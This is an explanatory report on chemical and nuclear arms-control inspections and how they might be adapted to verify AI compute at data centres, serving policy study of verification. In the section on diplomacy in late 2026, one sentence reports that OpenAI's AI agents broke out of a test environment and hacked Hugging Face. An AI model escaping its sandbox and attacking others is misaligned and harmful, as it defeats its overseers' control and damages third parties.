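# Routine and challenge inspections in chemical and nuclear arms control, and their adaptation to AI data centres

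## What routine and challenge inspections are

Arms control treaties provide for two broad kinds of on-site inspection. In a routine inspection, international inspectors visit a site that a state has already reported and check that the report is true. In a challenge inspection, they go at short notice to a site where another government suspects cheating, even if no state has reported the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, also makes routine inspections and has its own powers to investigate doubts. Researchers now propose that states check one another's promises about artificial intelligence in a similar way, and data centres would be the obvious places to inspect.

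### The two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of chemical weapons. The Convention also bans developing, making, acquiring, transferring and stockpiling them, and requires members to destroy any they own. It had 125 members in 1999, when the arms control analyst Smithson reviewed its first two years in *Still Rudderless*. By 2025 it had 193, with Egypt, Israel and North Korea among the few non-members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its inspectors work for a Technical Secretariat. An Executive Council of 41 member states oversees the Secretariat and considers doubts about compliance.

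The nuclear system is based on an older treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while every other member promises never to acquire any. The usual count of 191 members includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty leaves inspection to the IAEA, a body in Vienna that dates from 1957 and also promotes civilian nuclear power. Members without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement with the agency, which then applies IAEA safeguards. Roughly, this means that it audits the state's accounts of its nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them against what is physically there.

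### True declarations and complete ones

Chemical and nuclear inspection systems both start from a declaration, a state's formal report of the sites, materials or equipment that a treaty covers. A chemical declaration includes weapons stores, former weapons factories and commercial plants that handle certain chemicals above a set quantity. A nuclear declaration includes facilities such as reactors and enrichment plants, and the uranium and plutonium they hold.

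An undeclared site is one that a state should have declared but did not, whether or not it hides a weapon. The United States, for example, failed to declare its chemical industry for more than two years after the Convention took effect, because Congress was slow to pass the implementing law and federal agencies then argued over who should carry it out. Smithson warned that other members could use this failure as a pretext for leaving things out of their own declarations.

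A routine inspection is a planned or randomly selected visit to a declared site, and it requires no suspicion. Inspectors count, measure, read the records and sometimes take samples, then compare the results with the declaration. Over years of visits, they also learn what normal operation looks like at that site, which makes later changes easier to notice.

An inspection on suspicion is any inspection that starts from a doubt about compliance. In chemical arms control, this is called a challenge inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the special inspection, which the IAEA itself calls when its information is not enough to verify that a state complies.

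Suppose a state declares three plants and secretly runs a fourth. Routine inspectors can visit the three plants every month, find every drum and logbook in order, and correctly report that what the state declared is true, while learning very little about the fourth. To test whether a declaration is also complete, inspectors need the right to visit places that are not on it. The IAEA calls these two properties correctness and completeness. The difference mattered in Iraq, which pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites.

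This division is not strict. A government may request a challenge inspection of a declared plant if it suspects that the plant is making something undeclared. A routine inspector may also find signs of possible undeclared activity, such as an unexplained invoice or pipe.

Much of the suspicion that prompts an inspection comes from outside the inspectorate. Governments rely heavily on "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing, which they can use without anyone's permission. A satellite can show a new building, a fence or an unusual amount of waste heat, but it seldom shows what people are doing inside. On-site inspections help to establish that.

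### Where challenge inspection came from

For most of the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union let the other's inspectors onto its military sites, so their arms agreements covered things a satellite could count. In 1984 US Vice President George Bush presented a draft chemical weapons treaty in Geneva to the Conference on Disarmament, where states were negotiating the ban. The draft's central provision was challenge inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal. Smithson calls the idea "nothing short of revolutionary" and writes that it shocked other governments, because arms control monitoring had until then relied solely on national technical means, such as satellites. That last claim is somewhat too strong, since IAEA inspectors had been visiting civilian nuclear plants for years, but it is fair as a description of the superpowers, which had never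 carried out even a routine inspection of each other.

In September 1986, the states taking part in a European conference on military confidence-building agreed to give 42 days' notice of large troop movements, invite observers to manoeuvres, and accept inspections from the air and on the ground. The early inspections were tense and followed the rules closely. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. According to Smithson, it was the first disarmament agreement to include routine inspections, and the two sides carried out their first round in mid-1988. Under the treaty, the United States installed a large X-ray machine at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk to check that the rail canisters leaving it did not contain a banned rocket stage.

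By the time negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, states were willing to consider letting foreign inspectors onto military sites. The negotiators kept challenge inspection in Article IX but gave the inspected state more protection than the 1984 draft had. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

Knowing how developers make and use a large AI model helps explain what an inspector might look for. In a training run, developers feed enormous quantities of text or other data to a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers a little at a time to improve the program's output. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference.

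Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding, and AI chips are processors that do many of these operations at once. A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses thousands of these chips, along with the power supply, cooling and cabling that let them work as one machine.

One addition or multiplication of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in a number format common in training. Newer chips are faster, so analysts often express a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity.

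The arithmetic shows why size matters to an inspector. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed:

- 100,000 H100s together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and finish in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- 10,000 H100s need about 290 days.
- 1,000 H100s need nearly eight years.

A developer who wants to train a very large model in secret, and soon, therefore has to hide a very large number of chips.

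This is the main reason proposals for checking AI agreements concentrate on chips. Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of a model, are easy to copy and leave no trace that a satellite or a customs officer could find. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the most capable general-purpose models by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, gives five arguments for starting with computing power. First, frontier AI cannot do without it, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips are physical and so detectable. Third, states can withhold chips from someone, which they cannot do with an idea. Fourth, chips can be counted. Fifth, few companies have the resources to build frontier models, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification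 system would need the consent of relatively few players.

Another reason is that the Board judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to an outside party. Inspectors might otherwise prefer to examine the model itself to see what it can do or is disposed to do.

The case for chips is persuasive for large training runs, but it has limits that chemical inspectors would recognise. The same H100s can train a banned model, serve a permitted one or simulate the weather, much as one chemical plant can make pesticides or chemical weapons. An inspector who counts chips learns what a site could do, but needs further evidence to find out what it has done. The Board adds that developers could rent capacity in another country, and that smugglers could divert or tamper with chips before they are installed.

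Some researchers hope that hardware could eventually report what it has been computing. The Board found no consensus. The most optimistic experts estimated that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. The Board also lists audits by people, tamper-resistant software records and protection for whistleblowers as ways of checking a developer's claims. On-site inspection is a form of audit by people, and it doesn't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

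### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

No treaty provides for inspecting data centres. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, but no government has adopted one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the European Union, the United States and China have rules or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI developers. These apply only to companies in the regulator's own territory and do not give one state the right to inspect facilities in another.

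The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency that month, convened a ministerial briefing. New York University's Center on International Cooperation, in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke at the meeting, along with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

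Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Of the proposals reported, this came closest to inspection, though the article does not mention on-site inspectors. Amodei also wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for shared reporting of AI incidents, and Altman also asked for common standards for measuring what models can do.

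The governments disagreed about whether there should be any international rules to verify. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the world must regulate AI as it had the atom. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when the United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new structure of global governance, according to Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026). China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue between governments to proceed by consensus, according to a Chinese account of the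 debate, Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

Washington and Beijing made more progress, though on smaller matters. After a summit that same week, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. American officials expected the dialogue to also cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced this afterwards, but in the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described no way for either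 side to check the other's compliance. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

*AI needs trust*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats this absence as the main obstacle to any agreement to slow frontier development. It argues that a state that cannot verify its rivals' compliance will assume the worst and cheat too, so verification tools have to come first. It also discusses who should inspect, since a country with its own frontier laboratories might go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on a competitor. Both points seem right, but better tools would remove only part of the difficulty. Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That is an objection to binding rules themselves, which a reliable method of inspection would not resolve.

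## Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

During routine inspections under the Convention, inspectors watch states destroy their declared chemical weapons, a task that is nearly finished. They also check that the ordinary chemical industry isn't making new ones, and this work has no end date. The rules for both are in the Verification Annex, the technical part of the treaty text that the OPCW publishes.

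### What states declare

A state that owned chemical weapons had to report each storage site by name and coordinates, with a site diagram and an inventory of the agents, munitions and containers there. It also had to report every factory that had made or filled chemical weapons since 1946.

Industry is harder to classify because many toxic chemicals have legitimate uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted use and their type and quantity fit that use. Bertha (2021) explains this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

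Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the negotiators also drew up three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine which plants a state must declare.

Schedule 1 covers warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas, plus a few ingredients that can be turned into them in one step. *Annexure on Chemicals*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), lists the treaty criteria, under which a Schedule 1 chemical must have "little or no use" for permitted purposes. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical attack. Most production must take place at a single small facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres.

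Schedule 2 chemicals are dangerous but have some commercial uses, generally in modest amounts. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

The Convention also covers "other chemical production facilities", which produce large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals. The rules are stricter where the product contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of those elements. Plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

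| Chemical | State must declare the site above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g a year (any amount if for protective purposes) | Same as for declaration |
| Schedule 2: the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals in part A | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 2: ingredients in part B | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
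| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the thresholds apply to production, processing and consumption, and a site must still be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, only production counts. Because declaration and inspection have separate thresholds, some declared plants never face a routine inspection. DESNZ, the government department that runs the UK's national authority, tells British firms in its guidance that most, but not all, declared sites are eligible for inspection.

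States report each year on the past year's activity and, for scheduled chemicals, on what they expect in the next. Categories lower in the table require less detail. The operator of a Schedule 2 plant reports tonnages, purposes and customers' countries. For a Schedule 3 plant, a range such as "200 to 1,000 tonnes" is enough. The entry for a plant making unlisted chemicals does not have to name them.

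The OPCW (2025) reported that 88 states declared facilities or activities for 2023, 68 of them by the deadline. Late declarations rarely indicate bad intent, but inspectors can't plan a visit to a plant they don't know about.

The Technical Secretariat can check some declarations without a visit by comparing states' trade figures. Each state declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each other country. If Germany reports selling Brazil 50 tonnes of a chemical and Brazil reports buying 20, the Secretariat can ask both states to explain the difference. This is one of the few parts of the routine system that tests whether a declaration is complete, but it works only for cross-border trade that at least one state reports.

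### How much access each type of plant gives

The more dangerous the chemical, the shorter the notice and the longer inspectors may stay.

| Type of plant | Minimum notice | Maximum duration | Annual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country (72 hours for a first inspection) | None fixed | None fixed; frequency depends on risk |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the plant | 96 hours | Two per site |
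| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | 24 hours | Two per site, and a national cap |
| Other chemical plants | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | 24 hours | Two per site, and a national cap shared with Schedule 3 |

The inspected state can agree to a longer stay. The annual cap for each state is three inspections plus 5% of the sites it has declared in the bottom two classes, up to a maximum of 20 inspections.

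At the more sensitive plants, a facility agreement between the state and the OPCW sets out how inspections will run. Each agreement covers one site and is based on a standard model. Every Schedule 1 facility must have one. A Schedule 2 plant must have one within 90 days of its first inspection, unless the state and the OPCW agree that it isn't needed. The Schedule 2 agreement also sets how often and how intensively the plant will be inspected. The other two classes of plant have an agreement only if the inspected state asks for one.

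A facility agreement settles in advance which buildings and records are relevant, so nobody has to argue about it when inspectors arrive. But each agreement takes time to negotiate, which would make them impractical for thousands of ordinary plants.

### One inspection, from notice to report

The OPCW's Director-General notifies the government at least 48 hours before an inspection team is due at a plant that uses a Schedule 2 chemical. The notice names the site, the inspectors, and where and when they will enter the country. The government has one hour to acknowledge it. The government may have struck individual inspectors off the approved list earlier, but it cannot object to anyone on the team after receiving the notice. In India, according to NACWC, escort officers go to the plant ahead of the team to help staff prepare.

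At the airport, officials may check that the team's instruments match the approved list. They must then help the team reach the plant within 12 hours of its arrival in the country.

Plant staff first brief the inspectors on what the site does, how it is laid out and what the safety rules are. The briefing may last no more than three hours, which in Indian practice also includes the site tour.

The inspectors then follow the chemical through the plant. They can look at the area where raw materials arrive, the pipes and flow meters that feed the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the control equipment, the product stores and the waste treatment area. They choose what to look at but may not operate anything themselves, so they have to ask if they want a valve opened. If something elsewhere on the site puzzles them, they can request access to it under the facility agreement or, if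 there isn't one, under managed access, the rules that let a site shield unrelated secrets.

The treaty gives inspectors access to the records they need to confirm that nobody has diverted the chemical and that production matches the declaration. They check that the quantities in those records add up. If the books show that the plant bought enough raw material for 60 tonnes of product but made 40, the inspectors will want to find out why. The missing third may be in a tank or in the waste, or the plant may have made an honest mistake about yield.

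Inspectors may interview any member of staff, with a government representative in the room. The representative can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing, and the report can note any refusal to answer. This procedure is unlikely to lead anyone to admit a violation.

Plant staff take samples while the inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion of each sample. Where possible, the inspectors analyse the samples on site with their own equipment, looking for undeclared scheduled chemicals. If they have to send a sample away, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories test it independently.

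Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team reviews its preliminary findings with government representatives and plant staff. The team leader signs the findings, and a government representative countersigns to show that the state has seen them. The final report is due within ten days, and the state can attach comments. If doubts remain, the Director-General asks the state to explain. If the explanation does not resolve them, or the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council without delay.

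A visit to a Schedule 3 or other chemical plant follows the same steps, but the inspectors have weaker rights. They can see records only if the state agrees that the records would help, and they can send a sample to an outside laboratory only with the state's consent. The whole visit must be completed within 24 hours.

### Living at the destruction plants

By contrast, inspectors were continuously present at the plants where states destroyed their stockpiles, and had a right of access throughout the destruction.

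The Secretariat had to give the state a detailed verification plan at least 270 days before destruction began, and the Executive Council reviewed it. Inspectors arrived at least 60 days ahead to install and test their instruments. Once the plant was running, they received four hours' warning before each shipment of weapons left a store. They checked the shipment against its inventory when it arrived, tagged munitions for sampling, and tracked the chemical agent through the process until they had verified the end product and the mutilation of the metal parts.

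This produced very strong evidence, because inspectors had a declared total, saw what went in to be destroyed, and could check whether the remaining stock reached zero. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025) puts the total destroyed at 70,493.640 tonnes of Category 1 weapons (those based on Schedule 1 chemicals), which was everything that eight states had declared. The original deadline was 2007, and the United States destroyed the last of the stock in July 2023.

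The Secretariat ended its verification of weapons stores the same year. The OPCW carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections between 1997 and August 2025, an average of more than 120 a year, according to an OPCW summary made available by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2024 there were 29. Most of those concerned munitions left over from earlier wars, especially Japanese weapons abandoned in China. About 35,000 of the 154,000 items that China has declared have yet to be destroyed. Inspectors also made quarterly visits to an American site that was disposing of contaminated waste.

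Industry accounted for the other 200 inspections that year, and for 2,223 of the 3,530 days that inspectors spent in the field. The organisation spent much of its first quarter-century verifying the destruction of declared weapons, but its inspectors now mostly check industrial sites for signs of weapons activity.

### How the OPCW chooses plants

Schedule 1 facilities are few, and the Secretariat inspects them systematically. It chooses which Schedule 2 plants to inspect by risk, based on the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities stored, and how easily the plant could switch to making a weapon. It must also time inspections so that no plant can predict exactly when it will be inspected.

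For the remaining classes, the treaty prescribes weighted random selection. A computer draws the plants, and those with higher weights are more likely to be chosen. If a simple solvent factory has a weight of 1 and a flexible plant handling phosphorus compounds has a weight of 3, the second is three times as likely to be chosen in any draw. Selection remains random so that even the solvent factory's operator can't rule out an inspection.

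The weights are based on what the Secretariat knows about the plant and on a fair geographical spread of inspections. For other chemical plants, the treaty adds proposals from member states, on terms the members were to agree later. Geographical spread is a political consideration. It reassures countries that inspectors are not singling them out, but it can take inspections away from the plants that most need them.

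The national cap has the same effect. A country with 20 declared sites in these classes can receive four inspections a year, or an average of one per site every five years. A country with 340 sites reaches the maximum of 20 inspections a year, which makes the average interval 17 years. With 1,000 sites the maximum is still 20, and the interval is 50 years. The larger a country's chemical industry, the smaller the share of it the OPCW may inspect each year. China, which has the largest, received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's yearbook (UNODA). That is about 18 a year since 1997, including inspections of its Schedule 1 and 2 plants.

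The worldwide figures are not much better. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and the 200 inspections of 2024 went to 200 different sites:

- 5,000 sites ÷ 200 inspections a year = one visit every 25 years on average.

Plants vary widely around this average. Only hundreds of Schedule 2 plants qualify for inspection, and they received 42 visits, so each can expect one every several years. Other chemical plants received 137 visits. If they make up nine in ten of all the sites, or 4,500, their average wait is about 33 years. If we ignore the weights, such a plant has a 3% chance of a visit in a given year and more than a 70% chance of going a decade without one.

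Whether this deters a would-be violator depends on what they stand to lose. A 3% annual risk might be acceptable to a company manager but too high for a government that would face sanctions and disgrace.

### What routine inspections have found and what they miss

The clearest achievement is the destruction of the declared stockpiles. Inspectors also confirmed that states had destroyed 74 of the 97 declared weapons factories and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. Inspectors can visit a converted factory at any time for ten years. In 2024 they visited two, both in Libya.

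No routine industrial inspection is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. Inspectors do find more ordinary errors, such as wrong tonnages, plants in the wrong category, and sites that were missing from the list or have since closed. Correcting these errors matters because the lottery that selects sites for inspection draws from this list. Outsiders can't judge much beyond these findings, since the individual reports are confidential. Bertha concludes that the routine system seems to work effectively. This is clearly true for the stockpiles. For industry, the record would look equally clean if no one were cheating or if the cheating were happening where inspectors don't look. Syria, whose declaration was false, shows that the second possibility is real.

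The schedules don't list every chemical that could be used as a weapon. An unlisted chemical may still be a weapon under the general purpose criterion, but states don't have to declare it as one and inspectors don't sample for it. The Novichok nerve agents were unlisted in 2018, when someone used one to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. Member states then added the group to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020. Until that date, a plant making a Novichok would have counted only as a producer of an unlisted chemical containing phosphorus and fluorine, which a state need not declare below 30 tonnes a year, although a few grams are enough for an assassination. The Novichok amendment was the first change to the schedules, more than 20 years after the Convention took effect, and chemists can invent new agents much faster than that.

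Many of the "other" chemical plants are small multipurpose sites that make different products in batches, using the same vessels and pipes. Bertha points out that this flexibility makes them easier to convert to weapons production than large single-product plants, and argues for inspecting more of them. Inspections of these sites require five days' notice and are limited to one day. An operator could flush out a small production line in five days, though perhaps not well enough to remove every trace from the seals and waste tanks. The treaty's lightest inspections apply to some of the plants that could be converted most quickly, largely because there are so many of them.

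### The budget crisis of 2026

More visits would help with several of these problems, but in 2026 the OPCW was struggling to pay for the ones it had planned. The number had already fallen, and in March the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for "restoring 241 industry inspections" a year, which would shorten the average interval from 25 years to about 21.

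The United States, the largest contributor, then failed to pay. By late September it owed $17 million for the year, nearly a fifth of the budget, according to a letter in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) from the arms control scholar Gregory Koblentz and 18 other experts. The letter cites a July warning from the OPCW's independent financial advisers that the organisation might have to cancel or postpone inspections from as early as mid-August.

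On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of the annual budget of €83 million was missing. If the United States still owed $17 million by then, its debt made up about three quarters of the shortfall. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that she had also told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The destruction of newly found munitions in Syria was also at risk.

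The OPCW has not published how many industry inspections it lost in 2026. If the annual total fell by a quarter, as funding did, it would be 150, and at that rate the average plant would wait 33 years for a visit. Routine inspections are easy to cut because no government is waiting urgently for any particular result.

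## Routine inspections under IAEA safeguards

Nuclear inspectors work more like auditors than chemical inspectors do. Chemical inspectors mainly check whether a plant is making something forbidden, while nuclear inspectors also check whether all the uranium and plutonium that ever arrived at a plant is still there or has left for a declared destination. Nuclear material suits this accounting because it is hard to make, a weapon takes kilograms of it, and its radiation helps inspectors identify it.

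The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model text that sets the rules for routine inspections. Safeguards agreements based on it cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but full accounting starts only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so mines are exempt. The stated objective is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. To plan inspections, the IAEA had to quantify "significant" and "timely".

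### How much and how soon

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form of the element that most reactors and uranium bombs rely on. Enrichment plants raise that share. The IAEA classes uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 as highly enriched and treats it as usable in a weapon without further enrichment. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

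The agency's unit of concern is the significant quantity, which the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". This amount allows for material lost in manufacturing. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
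|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide and similar compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so at 20% enrichment a significant quantity is 125 kg of uranium. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

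These estimates guide the timeliness goals, which set how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. The goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a July letter. The agency has traditionally also allowed one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

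The agency estimates that converting plutonium oxide into metal parts takes one to three weeks, which is less than the month between checks. A state that had prepared everything in advance could therefore finish the parts before the next check. The goal limits how long a diversion can go unnoticed, but it doesn't guarantee that inspectors will notice it before the state has a weapon.

### Balancing the books

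The state does the first round of accounting. Each plant operator measures and records its nuclear material, a national authority sends the accounts to the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors check them with their own measurements.

The accounts divide plants into material balance areas. A material balance area is a zone, often a whole plant or a large part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can count what is inside. The state reports every change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Periodically, typically once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory, listing and measuring everything on hand, and inspectors verify the list. The two sets of figures then go into one equation:

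material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium might start the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receive 900 kg and ship 850 kg, leaving 350 kg on its books. If the operator then measures 345 kg, the material unaccounted for is 5 kg, more than half a significant quantity.

Material unaccounted for is the recorded stock minus the stock found when the plant takes inventory. Where the material comes in countable units, such as the numbered fuel assemblies at a power reactor, it should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. A plant that handles powder, liquid or gas will almost never reach zero, because scales and chemical analyses are slightly off, some powder stays in pipes and filters, and the plutonium content of waste is especially hard to measure. The figure can even be negative, which means the plant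 appears to have gained plutonium.

Inspectors therefore have to judge whether the difference is larger than measurement error would explain. The IAEA's glossary gives the expected error for each type of plant as a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread): 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. For the fuel plant above, 0.5% of the 900 kg received is 4.5 kg. Measurement error alone could therefore explain a discrepancy of 5 kg, so a discrepancy of that size would not show whether someone had taken plutonium.

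This problem grows with the size of the plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant balances its nuclear material accounts once a year with a 1% error, and inspectors raise an alarm when the apparent loss exceeds two standard deviations. If measurement errors are normally distributed, inspectors will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time, and their chances of detecting a real loss are as follows.

| Plutonium processed in a year | Standard deviation | Chance that a loss of 8 kg raises the alarm | Loss that would raise the alarm nine times in ten |
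|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 98% | 7 kg |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 16% | 26 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 3% | 262 kg |

At the largest plant, losing one significant quantity is barely more likely to trigger an alarm than losing nothing. By the agency's measure, a loss would have to be enough for more than 30 weapons before inspectors could expect to notice it. Repeating the measurements reduces only random errors, so if a scale always reads 0.5% too high, the average of a thousand weighings will be too high by the same amount.

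One remedy is to calculate the material balance more often. Under near real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed running records and shares them with the IAEA, so that a balance might cover a month instead of a year. At the largest plant, each monthly balance would cover about 670 kg. If the error stayed at 1%, the chance of noticing 8 kg taken in a single month would rise from 3% to about 21%. Someone could still take smaller amounts, such as 700 g a month, so inspectors also add up the discrepancies over time and look for a trend.

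Inspectors have to consider two main ways of hiding a theft in the accounts. The first is to record correctly that the material has left the container and hope that inspectors attribute the loss to measurement error, which is the weakness the table shows. An operator can make the gap look smaller by overstating how much plutonium went out as waste. The second is to take the material and leave the books unchanged, so that a can listed as holding 1 kg is empty. The material balance then shows no loss because the closing stock is false, and an inspector will discover the theft only by measuring that can.

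### How many cans to check

Measuring every container would take too long, so inspectors check a random sample. The sample size depends on how many containers a thief would have to falsify.

Let N be the number of items in store, d the number falsified and n the number the inspector checks. A falsified item escapes if it is among the N − n that the inspector doesn't choose, and the chance of that is 1 − n/N. The chance that all d of them escape is roughly this number multiplied by itself d times. The inspector decides what chance of missing them all is acceptable, calls it b, and sets the two equal:

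(1 − n/N)^d = b

Taking the d-th root of both sides gives 1 − n/N = b^(1/d), and rearranging gives the sampling rule:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

In a store of 100 cans, each supposed to contain 1 kg of plutonium, a thief who steals by emptying cans has to empty eight (d = 8) to get a significant quantity. If the inspector accepts a 10% chance of missing all eight (b = 0.1), the eighth root of b is about 0.75, so the inspector has to check about 25 cans.

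More exactly, the rule gives 25.01, and the agency always rounds up, so its inspectors would check 26 cans. This is slightly cautious because the rule treats each falsified can's chance of going unchecked as independent of the others. In fact, if one falsified can is unchecked, each of the others is slightly less likely to be. By exact calculation, checking 25 cans leaves a 9.1% chance of missing all eight, while checking 24 leaves 10.1%.

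The IAEA commonly uses three detection probabilities, 90%, 50% and 20%. The inspector would check 9 cans for a 50% chance of detection and 3 for a 20% chance.

The rule also shows why large stores take many checks to verify. If the store held 1,000 cans of 1 kg, the thief would still need to empty only eight, and the inspector would have to check 251. If the same 1,000 cans held 100 g each, the thief would have to empty 80, and the inspector would have to check only 29. The same reasoning applies to other countable items, including servers in a data centre.

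A cleverer thief could take 100 g from each of 80 one-kilogram cans. With 80 cans falsified, the inspector needs to sample only three, but must now be able to tell 900 g from 1 kg. A quick radiation reading would expose an empty can but might miss that difference. Inspectors therefore use fast tests on many of the sampled items and precise measurements, sometimes in a laboratory, on a few. The calculation assumes that the chosen test always recognises a falsified item, so the real chance of detection is lower when the test can miss one.

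### Seals, cameras and plant drawings

INFCIRC/153 makes accounting the fundamental measure and supports it with containment and surveillance, which in practice mostly means seals and cameras. If an inspector measures 26 cans, seals the door of the store and finds the seal intact a month later, that one check can replace measuring the cans again.

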